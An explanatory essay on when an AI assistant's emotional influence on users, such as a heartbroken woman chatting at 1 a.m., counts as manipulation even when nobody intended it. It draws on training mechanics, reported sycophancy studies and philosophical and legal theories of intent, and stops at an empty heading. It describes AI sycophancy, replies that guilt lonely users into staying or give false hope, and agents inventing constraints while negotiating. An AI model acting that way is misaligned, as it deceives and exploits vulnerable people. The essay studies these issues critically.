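# Telling emotional support from manipulation when an AI system influences people without anyone intending it

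## How an AI system can influence feelings without anyone planning it

An emotionally responsive AI system is a conversational AI system that reacts to a user's feelings. Some companies sell such systems as companions. Others sell general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person may ask one of these assistants for a spreadsheet formula and an hour later talk to it about a divorce. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected assistants to become counsellors and companions as well as research aids, and people now use them in all these roles.

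Surveys disagree on how many people use AI for emotional support, mostly because they ask about different things. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use them for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a figure of 27% of US adults in May 2026, but for a much wider category that, according to Newsday, includes entertainment, romantic chat, relationship advice and company when alone. Pew's 10% is therefore the better figure for emotional support. The Elon survey is more useful for showing how close the contact can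 be, since 39% of the people in that wider category agreed that AI "understands me better than most people".

An AI system that responds to a grieving person changes how that person feels, and sometimes what they do next. When a friend does this with guilt or flattery, people call it manipulation and ask what the friend wanted. An AI system may have the same effect on a user, but the same question may have no good answer. Its developer may never have wanted the behaviour or known about it, and it is doubtful that the system itself can want anything.

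### Four replies to Maya

Take an invented case. Maya's partner has recently left her. She has been talking to an assistant about it, and at 1 a.m. she types that she should go to bed. The assistant might answer in any of four ways:

- Reply A wishes her a warm good night and suggests that she ring her sister tomorrow.
- Reply B tells her that the assistant will miss her, and asks her to stay.
- Reply C tells her that her friends do not understand her as the assistant does, and that her ex will surely return.
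- Reply D gives accurate advice on sleep and ignores her distress.

Suppose also that nobody at the developer wrote these sentences or asked for anything like them. Each reply comes from habits the model acquired in training. Any of the four could affect whether Maya sleeps, whom she talks to tomorrow and what she expects of her ex.

### Where a model's habits come from

The first source of unplanned influence is human writing. A developer starts by training a model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, a letter of condolence as readily as a jealous lover's plea. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that such training data contain manipulative behaviour, and that language models trained on internet text seem to pick it up. This can happen even though nobody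 selected the manipulative passages when the developer chose the text.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company begins turning a base model into an assistant by training it on examples of ideal replies, some written by people and some by existing models. People make many deliberate choices at this stage, but the examples also contain patterns their writers weren't thinking about. Someone writing ideal replies about bereavement is thinking about kindness and accuracy, and may not notice that every reply ends by inviting another message. If an older model wrote the example, it also contains that model's habits.

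The next stage of training is reinforcement learning. The developer has the model write several responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training on user feedback uses the last of these signals to make the model produce more of the replies that users or raters approve of, for instance by counting clicks on a thumbs-up button. OpenAI finds the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that it can favour more agreeable responses. This can lead to sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or good for them.

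Reply C could arise if people in Maya's position tend to click thumbs-up when they read that their ex will return, and each click makes similar replies slightly more likely. This can happen without anyone wanting to give heartbroken people false hope, as long as the developer wants replies that users like and uses clicks to measure that. Carroll and colleagues would say that the training contains an incentive, meaning that the behaviour raises the reward the system receives during training. They add that a system may never act on an incentive, because the data are too limited or the training too short. No single reply can make a person dependent, so a system whose training rewards one reply at a time has less opportunity to learn to create dependence than one whose training rewards weeks of engagement. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces manipulation.

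Developers also write specifications, which state how their AI systems should behave. A specification shapes training because the developer can score replies against it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for example, describes one copy of the company's model Claude grading another's replies to invented relationship problems by how well they follow Anthropic's specification. This scoring removes some of the habits that nobody wanted, but not all of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully match its specification: training can inadvertently teach something contrary to it, no training covers every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

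A well-meant rule can also create an unplanned habit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's specification, considers the rule that the model should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Training the model to follow this rule even when the advice does not serve the person might teach it, more broadly, that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps the user. The document presents this as a risk and gives no measurements. If it is right, not every unplanned habit makes a model too warm, and Reply D could be the by-product of somebody's caution.

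The last layer is added after training by the business or person who builds a product on the model, whom Anthropic calls an operator and OpenAI calls a developer. Operators give the model standing instructions, usually in text the user doesn't see. OpenAI ranks these instructions below its own and above the user's. Operators can't override OpenAI's hard safety rules, but they can change defaults such as tone. So an operator can ask for an affectionate companion who enjoys long conversations. That is a choice of affection, but whether the operator also chose reply B is less clear, because the model drew on everything it learned in training to express affection at 1 a.m.

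### A habit that OpenAI traced to its source

Developers can seldom say exactly where a model's habit began. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless exception. After the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked into its verbal tics and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming at first, but some months and models later the mentions had become even more frequent, and OpenAI investigated again.

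OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions. To train it, OpenAI had used a reward signal meant to encourage playful, nerdy language. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, this signal tended to score a reply containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above a reply to the same task without either word. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Some of the model's outputs then became examples in later training data, which strengthened the habit further. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

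People made every decision that led to the goblins. They chose to offer a playful personality, designed the reward and reused the outputs, but none of them intended this result. A reward for warmth could spread "I'll miss you" in the same way that the reward for playfulness spread "goblin", and so produce reply B even in products where no one had asked for warmth. This is only an analogy, since a phrase that works on a lonely person may spread for different reasons than a funny word does. The word "unplanned" is also harder to apply once staff had seen the first goblins. They still hadn't intended the habit, but they knew about it, and if it had been harming people, leaving it in place would have been a decision.

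In a study closer to Maya's situation, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in roughly 38,000 conversations where people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. The classifier found it in 9% of the conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Often Claude had agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest. Anthropic suggests that because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, a one-sided story combined with pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. This is the company's interpretation of a pattern in transcripts, and it has not isolated the cause. If it is correct, training Claude to have two good qualities also produced sycophancy that Anthropic did not intend.

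### Between persuasion and coercion

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on what the word means. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence to weigh. Coercion uses force, or a threat so strong that no one could reasonably expect the person to resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates manipulation with a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote on informed consent in medicine. A patient does not want to take a drug. The doctor could explain why it is necessary or force the patient to take it, but instead makes clear that a refusal would be personally upsetting. The patient is unconvinced but intimidated, and takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation.

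Many innocent kinds of influence are also neither persuasion nor coercion. A candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day. A photograph of a smoker's lungs may contain no new information for someone who already knows the risks. Much of what people do for the bereaved, such as sitting with them or speaking gently, involves no argument. A definition of manipulation that included all of these would be too broad. In the sense that matters for Maya, manipulation is influence that is neither honest persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable, though exactly what it consists in remains disputed.

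That dispute combines a question of identification (which influences are manipulative, and what makes them so) with a question of evaluation (when manipulation is wrong, and why). The two are easy to confuse because the word "manipulation" already sounds like an accusation. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Many people would grant that Irving manipulated Tonya and that, on balance, he did right, while still thinking that an honest way of helping her would have been better. The answers to the two questions do constrain each other, however. Someone who defines manipulation as every influence other than persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that nobody may ever influence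 anyone except by argument, which would forbid most consolation.

People commonly identify manipulation by three marks. The first is that it bypasses reason, influencing someone without engaging their deliberation, as people once imagined subliminal advertising did. Read strictly, this excludes guilt trips, whose targets keep deliberating. The second is that it exploits vulnerability. In 1978, the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation partly as playing on a supposed weakness of the target, which might be fear, loneliness or exhaustion. The third is hidden intent, as when Iago poses as Othello's friend while working to ruin him. But people also call nagging manipulative, even though a teenager who nags for a new phone conceals nothing.

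Hidden intent is the hardest of these to apply to an AI system, because it assumes there is an intent to hide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever make people stay longer. It could easily settle on designs that anyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them. Carroll and colleagues, approaching the problem from engineering, find that notions of manipulation vary along four dimensions (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), and that each is difficult to measure and to build into a definition.

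There are four positions on such cases. On the intention view, manipulation requires a manipulator with some aim or motive, conscious or not. On the effect view, manipulation is a kind of damage to someone's beliefs, feelings or choices, whatever caused it. On the explanation view, whether something is manipulation depends on why the influencing behaviour exists, so judging an AI system means looking at its training. On the sceptical view, the concept probably has no sharp definition, and even a sharp definition probably couldn't settle what is wrong with reply B or reply C.

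## The view that manipulation requires an intention

Suppose Maya's sister rings at 1 a.m. and begs her not to hang up, because she is afraid of what Maya might do alone. On another night Maya's ex rings and uses the same words, because he wants to keep her from the friends who might talk her out of going back to him. Most people would say that only the ex manipulates her. The words are the same and their effect on Maya may be too, but the callers have different intentions.

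Robert Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that no list of manipulative techniques can be right, because every technique on it would also turn up in therapy, counselling or honest moral appeal. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight, plays on emotion as much as a con artist does. A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already thinks worth wanting uses a technique that a brainwasher could also use. On Noggle's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer intends to move the other person.

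### What a manipulator has to be after

Noggle pictures belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Iago does this to Othello's beliefs and to his jealousy. A man who sulks until his friend agrees to his choice of restaurant does it too, if both know it is her turn to choose. He tells her nothing false, but he makes his preference seem more important than it should. Noggle's view is a version of the trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* ranks as the most influential.

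Reasonable people disagree about which emotions fit a situation, so the definition must specify whose standard applies. Noggle uses the influencer's. Lying works the same way, since a person who asserts what she believes to be false is lying even if it happens to be true. He also thinks that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it, and an influencer can be sure only of her own view of what the other person should think and feel. Under Noggle's standard, sincerity is a complete defence against the charge of manipulation. An advertiser isn't manipulating anyone if he believes his own claims, and neither is a racist who spreads fears that he shares, although Noggle adds that he may be worse than a racist who is only pretending.

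The trickery account fits reply C, which gives Maya a false hope about her ex and a false suspicion of her friends. It fits nagging and emotional blackmail less well, because the target may end up with no faulty belief or feeling. Noggle's later Mistake Account covers such cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake in cases of pressure is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Noggle defended the account in a 2025 book and discusses it again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

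Reply B could work through akrasia. Maya has typed that she should go to bed, so if "I'll miss you" keeps her up, she is doing what she thinks she shouldn't, even if she believes nothing false. It is less clear that all pressure works this way. A parent who gives in to a nagging teenager may have sensibly judged that peace is worth the price of a phone. An intention view also has to add that somebody intended the mistake, since a badly placed road sign can cause one too.

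Marcia Baron, a philosopher who has written on manipulativeness as a vice, doesn't think manipulation requires a wish to lead someone astray. She describes a manipulator's state of mind as "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get another person to do what she wants but is reckless about how, giving too little thought to the other person as someone who makes their own decisions. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim. Baron places manipulativeness at one end of a scale, with unwillingness to interfere, even to stop a friend from driving home drunk, at the other. This scale suits Maya's case because it allows for errors in both directions. Reply B is too demanding of her, and reply D, which gives sleep tips but doesn't mention her distress, may offer too little.

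Kate Manne relaxes the condition further with the case of Joan, who gives her relatives extravagant presents when she thinks they should give her more attention. The presents are a way of making the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who holds a stricter view can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. If the case is convincing, manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention, but it still requires a motive, such as Joan's wish for attention. Reply B resembles one of her presents because it shows affection in a way that makes leaving feel unkind. It is hard, however, to find anything in the assistant, or behind it, that corresponds to Joan's motive.

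### Accidents and blame

If manipulation requires an intention, accidental influence doesn't count. A song on the radio may make Maya cry and ring her ex, but nobody has manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why the difference matters morally. Passengers in a packed subway car can't help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was unavoidable. Conversation with a grieving person is similar, because any reply will affect her feelings somehow. A concept of manipulation would be of little use there if it couldn't distinguish deliberate acts like Jones's from unavoidable influence.

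An intention also belongs to someone, and that person can answer for it. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* disputes that this helps with algorithms. It recommends a concept of manipulation that requires no intention, so that we can identify the algorithm itself as the manipulator without worrying about what particular engineers intended. This may be good advice about where to look for the fault, but an algorithm can't apologise or pay compensation, so we would still have to decide which people should.

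Intentions are hard to prove, as Noggle concedes. To find out whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, one would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what he expected his own words to do. Noggle therefore prefers norms that make people feel guilty about manipulating others over a system of blame and punishment, but such norms only work on those who have a conscience. A company's aims may be easier to establish than a friend's, because the company leaves records of what it measured and rewarded. The aims of a language model, if it has any, are much harder to establish.

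### Manipulation-like influence

Applied to AI, the simplest version of the intention view is that there is no manipulation without an intention, whatever the effect on the user. Sven Nyholm gives a more careful version in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022). He starts from Baron's account, on which manipulation takes three main forms: deception, pressure, and playing on someone's emotions, needs or weaknesses of character. Manipulativeness in this sense is a vice for which we hold people responsible. Nyholm grants that a self-driving car is an agent of a kind, since it gets from A to B without a driver. But he judges that no technology of the time, including the car, could act on moral reasons or bear responsibility for failing to.

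Even so, he thinks a technology can relate to people in a "manipulation-like" way. He compares this to a robot that reproduces the facial expressions and behaviour of a sad person without the inner experience. A machine can likewise reproduce much of what a manipulator does. In the same volume, Jessica Pepp and colleagues discuss a more relaxed option, which is to say figuratively that machines manipulate us, much as people say that the printer hates them.

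Reply B is manipulation-like on any reading. In it, the AI system claims to have a feeling and asks Maya to stay up for the sake of that feeling. A person who did this would be playing on her emotions and perhaps deceiving her. But the label doesn't settle how bad the reply is for Maya. If it is as bad as the same words from a manipulative friend, anyone writing rules for AI systems has reason to treat the two alike, and the distinction between manipulation and manipulation-like influence matters only for blame. If it is less bad, someone needs to explain why. Nyholm treats the influence as serious, arguing that manipulative technology threatens the meaning in people's lives, much as manipulation between people threatens their relationships.

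### Children, habits and automated tests

The view that manipulation requires a particular intention also has trouble with human cases. Small children wheedle and sulk before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require. Some adults manipulate out of habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who describes manipulative behaviour in some patients with personality disorders as an integral part of how they deal with people. Youth or illness may make these children and patients less blameworthy, but it would be odd to conclude that they cannot manipulate people.

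Noggle accepts part of this odd conclusion. He argues that a child who sulks because he really believes his wishes matter more than other people's is not manipulating anyone, just as someone who repeats an honest error is not lying. Baron and Manne don't have to agree, because the child wants the sweets and doesn't care how he gets them. The habitual manipulator usually wants something too, even if she no longer notices it. These cases therefore count against only the stricter intention views.

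Automated A/B testing is a problem for the looser views as well. An A/B test compares versions of something on real users, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's hypothetical algorithm does. Suppose such a program tests farewell messages and selects reply B. The program presumably doesn't have even the unacknowledged kind of wanting that Joan has, and no employee has ever read the sentence. If manipulation depends only on the motives of whoever or whatever picked the sentence, a company could eliminate the manipulation, and escape the charge, by replacing a human marketer with the program, even though Maya's night would go exactly the same way.

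The best reply is that the manipulator is the company, or the people in it. Somebody decided that the program should maximise further chatting, and somebody decided that nobody needed to check how it did so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as one way to keep manipulation tied to human minds, by holding that an algorithm manipulates when its designer took too little care to keep it from doing so. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* likewise counts negligence about whether an influence reveals reasons to its target as manipulation.

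### The company as manipulator

Nyholm describes how this can be true even when the software performs most of the tasks. People design, monitor and update a system, decide whether to keep using it, and reach their own goals through it. He thinks such a team of humans and machines can manipulate someone, and gives recommender systems and social media platforms as examples.

If staff had picked reply B because it keeps lonely people talking, the company would have manipulated Maya on every version of the intention view. But nobody picked it, so the charge has to rest on recklessness or negligence. Gervais and Nay explain the legal difference in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). Under the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal statutes, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would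 have noticed. They argue that as evidence accumulates about how AI systems behave, the companies that deploy them can less and less plausibly claim ignorance. A company that declines to run tests it could easily run may even count as wilfully blind, which the law treats as equivalent to knowing.

However, Baron's condition requires an aim to get someone to do something, as well as recklessness about the means. Suppose the developer trained its model to produce longer conversations and never asked how the model did so. The developer wanted people like Maya to keep talking and was careless about the means, which meets Baron's condition fairly well, even though nobody at the company wanted reply B in particular. Suppose instead that the developer rewarded warmth because staff thought unhappy people deserve a kind answer, and the plea to stay came along with the warmth, as the goblins came along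 with playfulness in OpenAI's models. This developer wasn't trying to influence when Maya went to bed. It may have been careless, but so is a firm that sells a faulty heater, and nobody would say that the firm manipulates its customers. Whether the company manipulated Maya therefore depends on what it was training for, and its records could show that.

The answer may also change over time. Suppose users complain that the assistant makes them feel guilty about going to bed. If managers read the complaints and keep the plea because long conversations look good in the quarterly figures, they now have the aim that was missing at launch. If they keep it only because retraining is expensive, they are reckless about a known harm but still don't want Maya to stay up. Gervais and Nay argue that continuing to deploy a system without meaningful safeguards may at some point be a gross deviation from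 reasonable standards in itself, and no longer mere inadvertence.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, reach a similar conclusion about moral responsibility by a different route. They treat talking to a chatbot as a way of engaging with a fictional character, and compare chatbots with novels and video games on, among other things, how much control the creator has over the content and what kind of engagement the medium encourages. They conclude that AI companies are morally responsible when the use of a chatbot leads to self-harm or harm to others. Their reason is that the companies, though they can't perfectly control what a chatbot writes, keep some control after release and can monitor how people use it. A novelist can't monitor readers or change copies already sold.

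The argument relies on what Voinea and colleagues call a minimal account of moral responsibility. It gives good grounds for holding a developer responsible if reply B does harm, but it doesn't follow that the developer manipulated Maya. A landlord who ignores a rotten stair is responsible when a tenant falls, but he didn't push her. One reason for requiring an intention was that it tells us whom to blame, and that reason is much weaker if we can blame a company for reply B without finding an intention. A defender of the intention view can still say that using someone's loneliness on purpose is a more serious wrong than failing to notice that a product does so, and that "manipulation" is the right word for the more serious wrong.

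### Whether the system itself could have the intention

The remaining possibility is that the assistant has an intention of its own. Carroll and colleagues define intention without referring to consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if, in performing it, the system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about the system's moral status, and they say its designers remain responsible for its safety.

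Intent in this functional sense is more than an incentive, since a model may never learn to act on an incentive. A model with random settings could in principle produce a perfectly manipulative sentence by chance, without any such intent.

Carroll and colleagues describe several proposals for detecting functional intent. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and had no better option given its goals and its model of the world. This test is difficult to apply to a language model, whose goals and model of the world, if it has them, are not written down anywhere. Henry Ashton, drawing on criminal law, sets four conditions for intending a result: the system had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits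 it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopted Ashton's conditions to define the phrase "purposefully manipulative" from a draft of that law.

Suppose the result is that Maya stays. The assistant had alternatives, since it could have given reply A. It can observe the result to some extent, because it receives her next message if she writes one. Foresight is harder to establish. A model may well correctly predict, when asked, how a lonely person would respond to "I'll miss you", but that doesn't show that any such prediction played a part in writing the sentence. Whether the result benefits the system depends on its training. A model gains nothing from a longer conversation if its training rewarded one approved reply at a time, but if long conversations were rewarded, the model has at least been shaped by a reward that her staying would have increased. Two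 assistants could therefore give Maya the same reply even though only one of them meets the conditions.

Another test is whether the system adapts. Carroll and colleagues borrow the idea that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could simulate two groups of users and let the assistant find out which group it is dealing with. One group stays when the assistant pleads, and the other leaves when it pleads but stays when it asks about their day. If the assistant switches to whatever keeps each group talking, it appears to be following a plan rather than a habit of telling everyone "I'll miss you". Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal workings, might eventually give more direct evidence by showing whether a prediction about whether Maya would stay helped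 to produce the reply.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on how purposeful AI agents are. In one, they asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system, and sabotaged the work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different task, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and made up budget limits and cost constraints that nobody had given them. So an agent can use deceptive means that no human asked for, but in both experiments a human had supplied the goal. If an operator tells a companion app to keep users engaged, reply B may be like the made-up budget limit, an unplanned means to an assigned end. If nobody gave the assistant such a goal, these results don't show whether it has one.

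For legal purposes, Gervais and Nay think the question about the machine's mind can be set aside. Courts have always inferred intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. The two authors suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far it acts on its own initiative
- whether it persists towards a goal when it meets obstacles
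- whether its design invites people to rely on it
- how opaque its workings are
- how risky the setting is, and how vulnerable the users.

Reply B would score high on reliance and, because it is sent at 1 a.m. after a break-up, on vulnerability, but a single reply shows little persistence. Opacity and vulnerability are reasons for a court not to demand proof of intention from someone who could never obtain it, but they are hardly signs that anything was intended. "Intent" in this legal sense is a way of assigning responsibility, and a philosopher who thinks that manipulation requires a real motive needn't accept that legal intent is evidence of one.

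Gervais and Nay also insist that people remain responsible. They see no point in assigning guilt to a system that nobody can punish, deter or shame. They draw a comparison with the law on animals, which makes owners and keepers answer for the harm their animals do without deciding what the animal had in mind. The case against an AI developer can be stronger than the case against a dog's owner, because people choose the objectives an AI system is trained to pursue. Since the five factors serve different purposes in different branches of law, Gervais and Nay would allow the same conduct to count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

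## The view that manipulation is a kind of effect on a person

If reply C leaves Maya waiting for an ex who isn't coming back and avoiding the friends who could help her, it harms her in the same way whether it came from a schemer, a careless company or a reward signal. On the effect view, that harm makes the reply manipulative even if nobody intended it.

The philosopher Allen Wood argued in 2014 that there can be manipulation without a manipulator, using markets and advertising as examples. A thousand firms may each intend only to sell a little more shampoo, yet together they can make a whole population ashamed of its hair. Wood also wants words like "manipulation" to pick out "objective facts about a situation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that give people reasons to condemn it. The state of Maya's beliefs after reply C is such a fact, and one can investigate it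 without knowing anyone's intentions.

Klenk makes this easier to accept by separating manipulative behaviour, which the influencer does, from manipulated behaviour, which the influenced person does. The first may cause the second, but Klenk thinks manipulated behaviour needs its own account. He explains it by an injustice, which technology can bring about or make possible.

Wood's claim doesn't specify what the damage is, but Anne Barnhill's definition, also from 2014, does. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that typically don't serve the person's self-interest, or probably don't in the circumstances. These ideals resemble Noggle's settings for his three levers, but her definition depends on where a lever ends up, whereas his depends on where the influencer meant to move it.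 An advertiser who believes his own false claims isn't manipulating anyone on Noggle's account, but his sincerity doesn't rule out manipulation on Barnhill's, at least if the ideals are objective. She thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether they are.

The word "directly" separates changing a person's attitudes from changing her options. An app that hid its log-out button would change Maya's options, whereas reply B changes how she feels about leaving. The clause about self-interest is meant to exclude some harmless lapses, such as groundless confidence that helps her through a job interview. But to apply the definition, someone has to decide how much hope is right for a woman whose partner left her last week.

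### Beliefs and choices that a person would endorse

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) leaves that judgement to a better-informed version of the person herself. A statement by an AI system, which can be of any length, is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move what she does further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has been presented with all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the matter.

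These conditions are less demanding than those philosophers usually set. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, mostly in public records, so nobody has to imagine what an all-knowing adviser would tell the person. She has seen the records but may have misunderstood them, and she may reason badly. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could actually, or nearly, put people in to observe what they believe and do.

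The advice that the informed person would give her actual self is what matters, and it may differ from what she would do in her own position. An informed Maya might not need to talk the break-up through with someone who knows them both, but she might still advise Maya as she is at 1 a.m. to do so.

Tarsney rejects an objective standard, on which speech is deceptive if it leads people away from the truth or the evidence, and manipulative if it leads them to act harmfully, because it would allow, and perhaps require, a well-meaning system to mislead people. Such a system might hide the side effects of vaccines so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get people to exercise. Someone would have to decide which beliefs are justified and which ends are good, and Tarsney expects that the standard would end up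 reflecting the beliefs and values of developers and regulators.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses the idea of endorsement. It describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Tarsney requires endorsement but not arguments. On his account, an adviser so trustworthy that people believe it without thinking does not mislead them, even though it bypasses their deliberation, as long as they would endorse what it led them to believe. He also doesn't require manipulation to be covert, because advertisements can work on people who know exactly what an advertisement is.

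### Reply C in numbers

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 30% chance that her ex will return, but under semi-ideal conditions she would say 10%. After reading reply C, she says 60%. Her estimate was 20 percentage points from the one she would endorse and is now 50 points away, so the reply was deceptive about whether he will return.

For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure is zero when two sets of probabilities match, and it penalises confident errors heavily. If *q* is the probability that Maya would endorse and *p* the one she has, it is

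*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With *q* at 0.1, the result is about 0.12 when *p* is 0.3 and about 0.55 when *p* is 0.6. By this measure, reply C has taken her nearly five times as far from the belief she would endorse.

The test has the odd consequence that the same bleak reply can be deceptive or not, depending on what the person believed beforehand. Suppose the assistant had told Maya that her ex would never come back, and her estimate had dropped from 30% to 2%. She would have moved from 20 points away from the endorsed belief of 10% to 8 points away, so the reply would not be deceptive, even though it overstated the case. If she had started at 15%, the same reply would have moved her from 5 points away to 8, so it would be deceptive.

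Researchers can easily get two of the three figures by asking people how likely they think something is before and after they talk to a model. The third figure, Maya's 10%, is much harder to get. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of each model. Personal matters are harder still, because public records may show how often separated couples reunite, but not what Maya's ex feels or whether her friends understand her.

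For choices, Tarsney uses a ranking instead, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between going to bed and staying up. Suppose that Maya would have logged off at 1 a.m. if the assistant had said nothing to influence her, and that reply B keeps her talking until three. The reply is manipulative if it tends to have this result and if, from the semi-ideal vantage point, she would regard staying as worse for her than logging off. She probably would if she had work in the morning. But if she would otherwise have lain awake in despair until five, she might be glad she stayed, and then the reply was not manipulative. The ranking shows only whether staying is worse than going to bed, not how much worse, so it treats a reply that makes her lose ten minutes of sleep the same as one that makes her lose her job.

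### What a grieving person would endorse

Critics of manipulation sometimes judge what other people would choose freely by what they themselves find sensible. Sarah Skwire made this complaint in 2015 about *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skwire suggests that they call certain sales practices manipulative because they themselves find the resulting purchases so irrational. Tarsney's standard avoids this problem in principle because it relies on Maya's own verdict. If she would still say 60% after seeing all the records and thinking for as long as she needed, reply C did not deceive her, even if her answer is foolish.

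An assistant has to reply before Maya can give her verdict, so in practice somebody has to guess it, and grief makes this unusually hard. She may need several months to judge whether the relationship is over. By then she may no longer love her ex, and it isn't obvious that the judgement of someone who has stopped caring should determine how much hope is appropriate for someone who still cares. Developers could ask people who have been through a separation which replies they were later glad of, and train a system to predict their answers. The system would then suit typical users better than unusual ones, such as those who never stop hoping and don't regret it.

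Kind omissions are a harder test. Suppose a widower pastes in his wife's hospital notes and asks whether she suffered. The notes suggest that she was in pain for about an hour. The assistant answers that the nurses stayed with her and that she had morphine. Both statements are true, but they leave him believing that she felt nothing. Tarsney's account covers selected truths as well as falsehoods. One of his examples is a news channel that constantly reports crimes by members of one group without ever saying that the group is unusually criminal. On this account, the assistant has deceived the widower if he would endorse a different belief after reading the notes properly.

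He wouldn't have that complaint if the assistant had gently said that the notes describe her last hours and asked whether he wanted to go through them. That reply leaves out the same fact but doesn't move his belief away from what he would endorse. Much ordinary tact works this way, as does reply A, which doesn't mention Maya's ex. Tarsney's standard therefore permits silence on a painful subject more readily than a comforting selection of facts.

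Even the selection may pass Tarsney's test. He uses "endorse" to mean endorse as rational "or otherwise appropriate" in the person's actual circumstances. The widower, looking back with full information, might say that the softer belief was appropriate for him that night. Tarsney doesn't develop this possibility, and his vaccine example suggests that he wouldn't want a developer to assume the widower's endorsement. But if people do endorse merciful beliefs, his test rules out less comfort than it first appears to.

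### A stricter standard for machines than for friends

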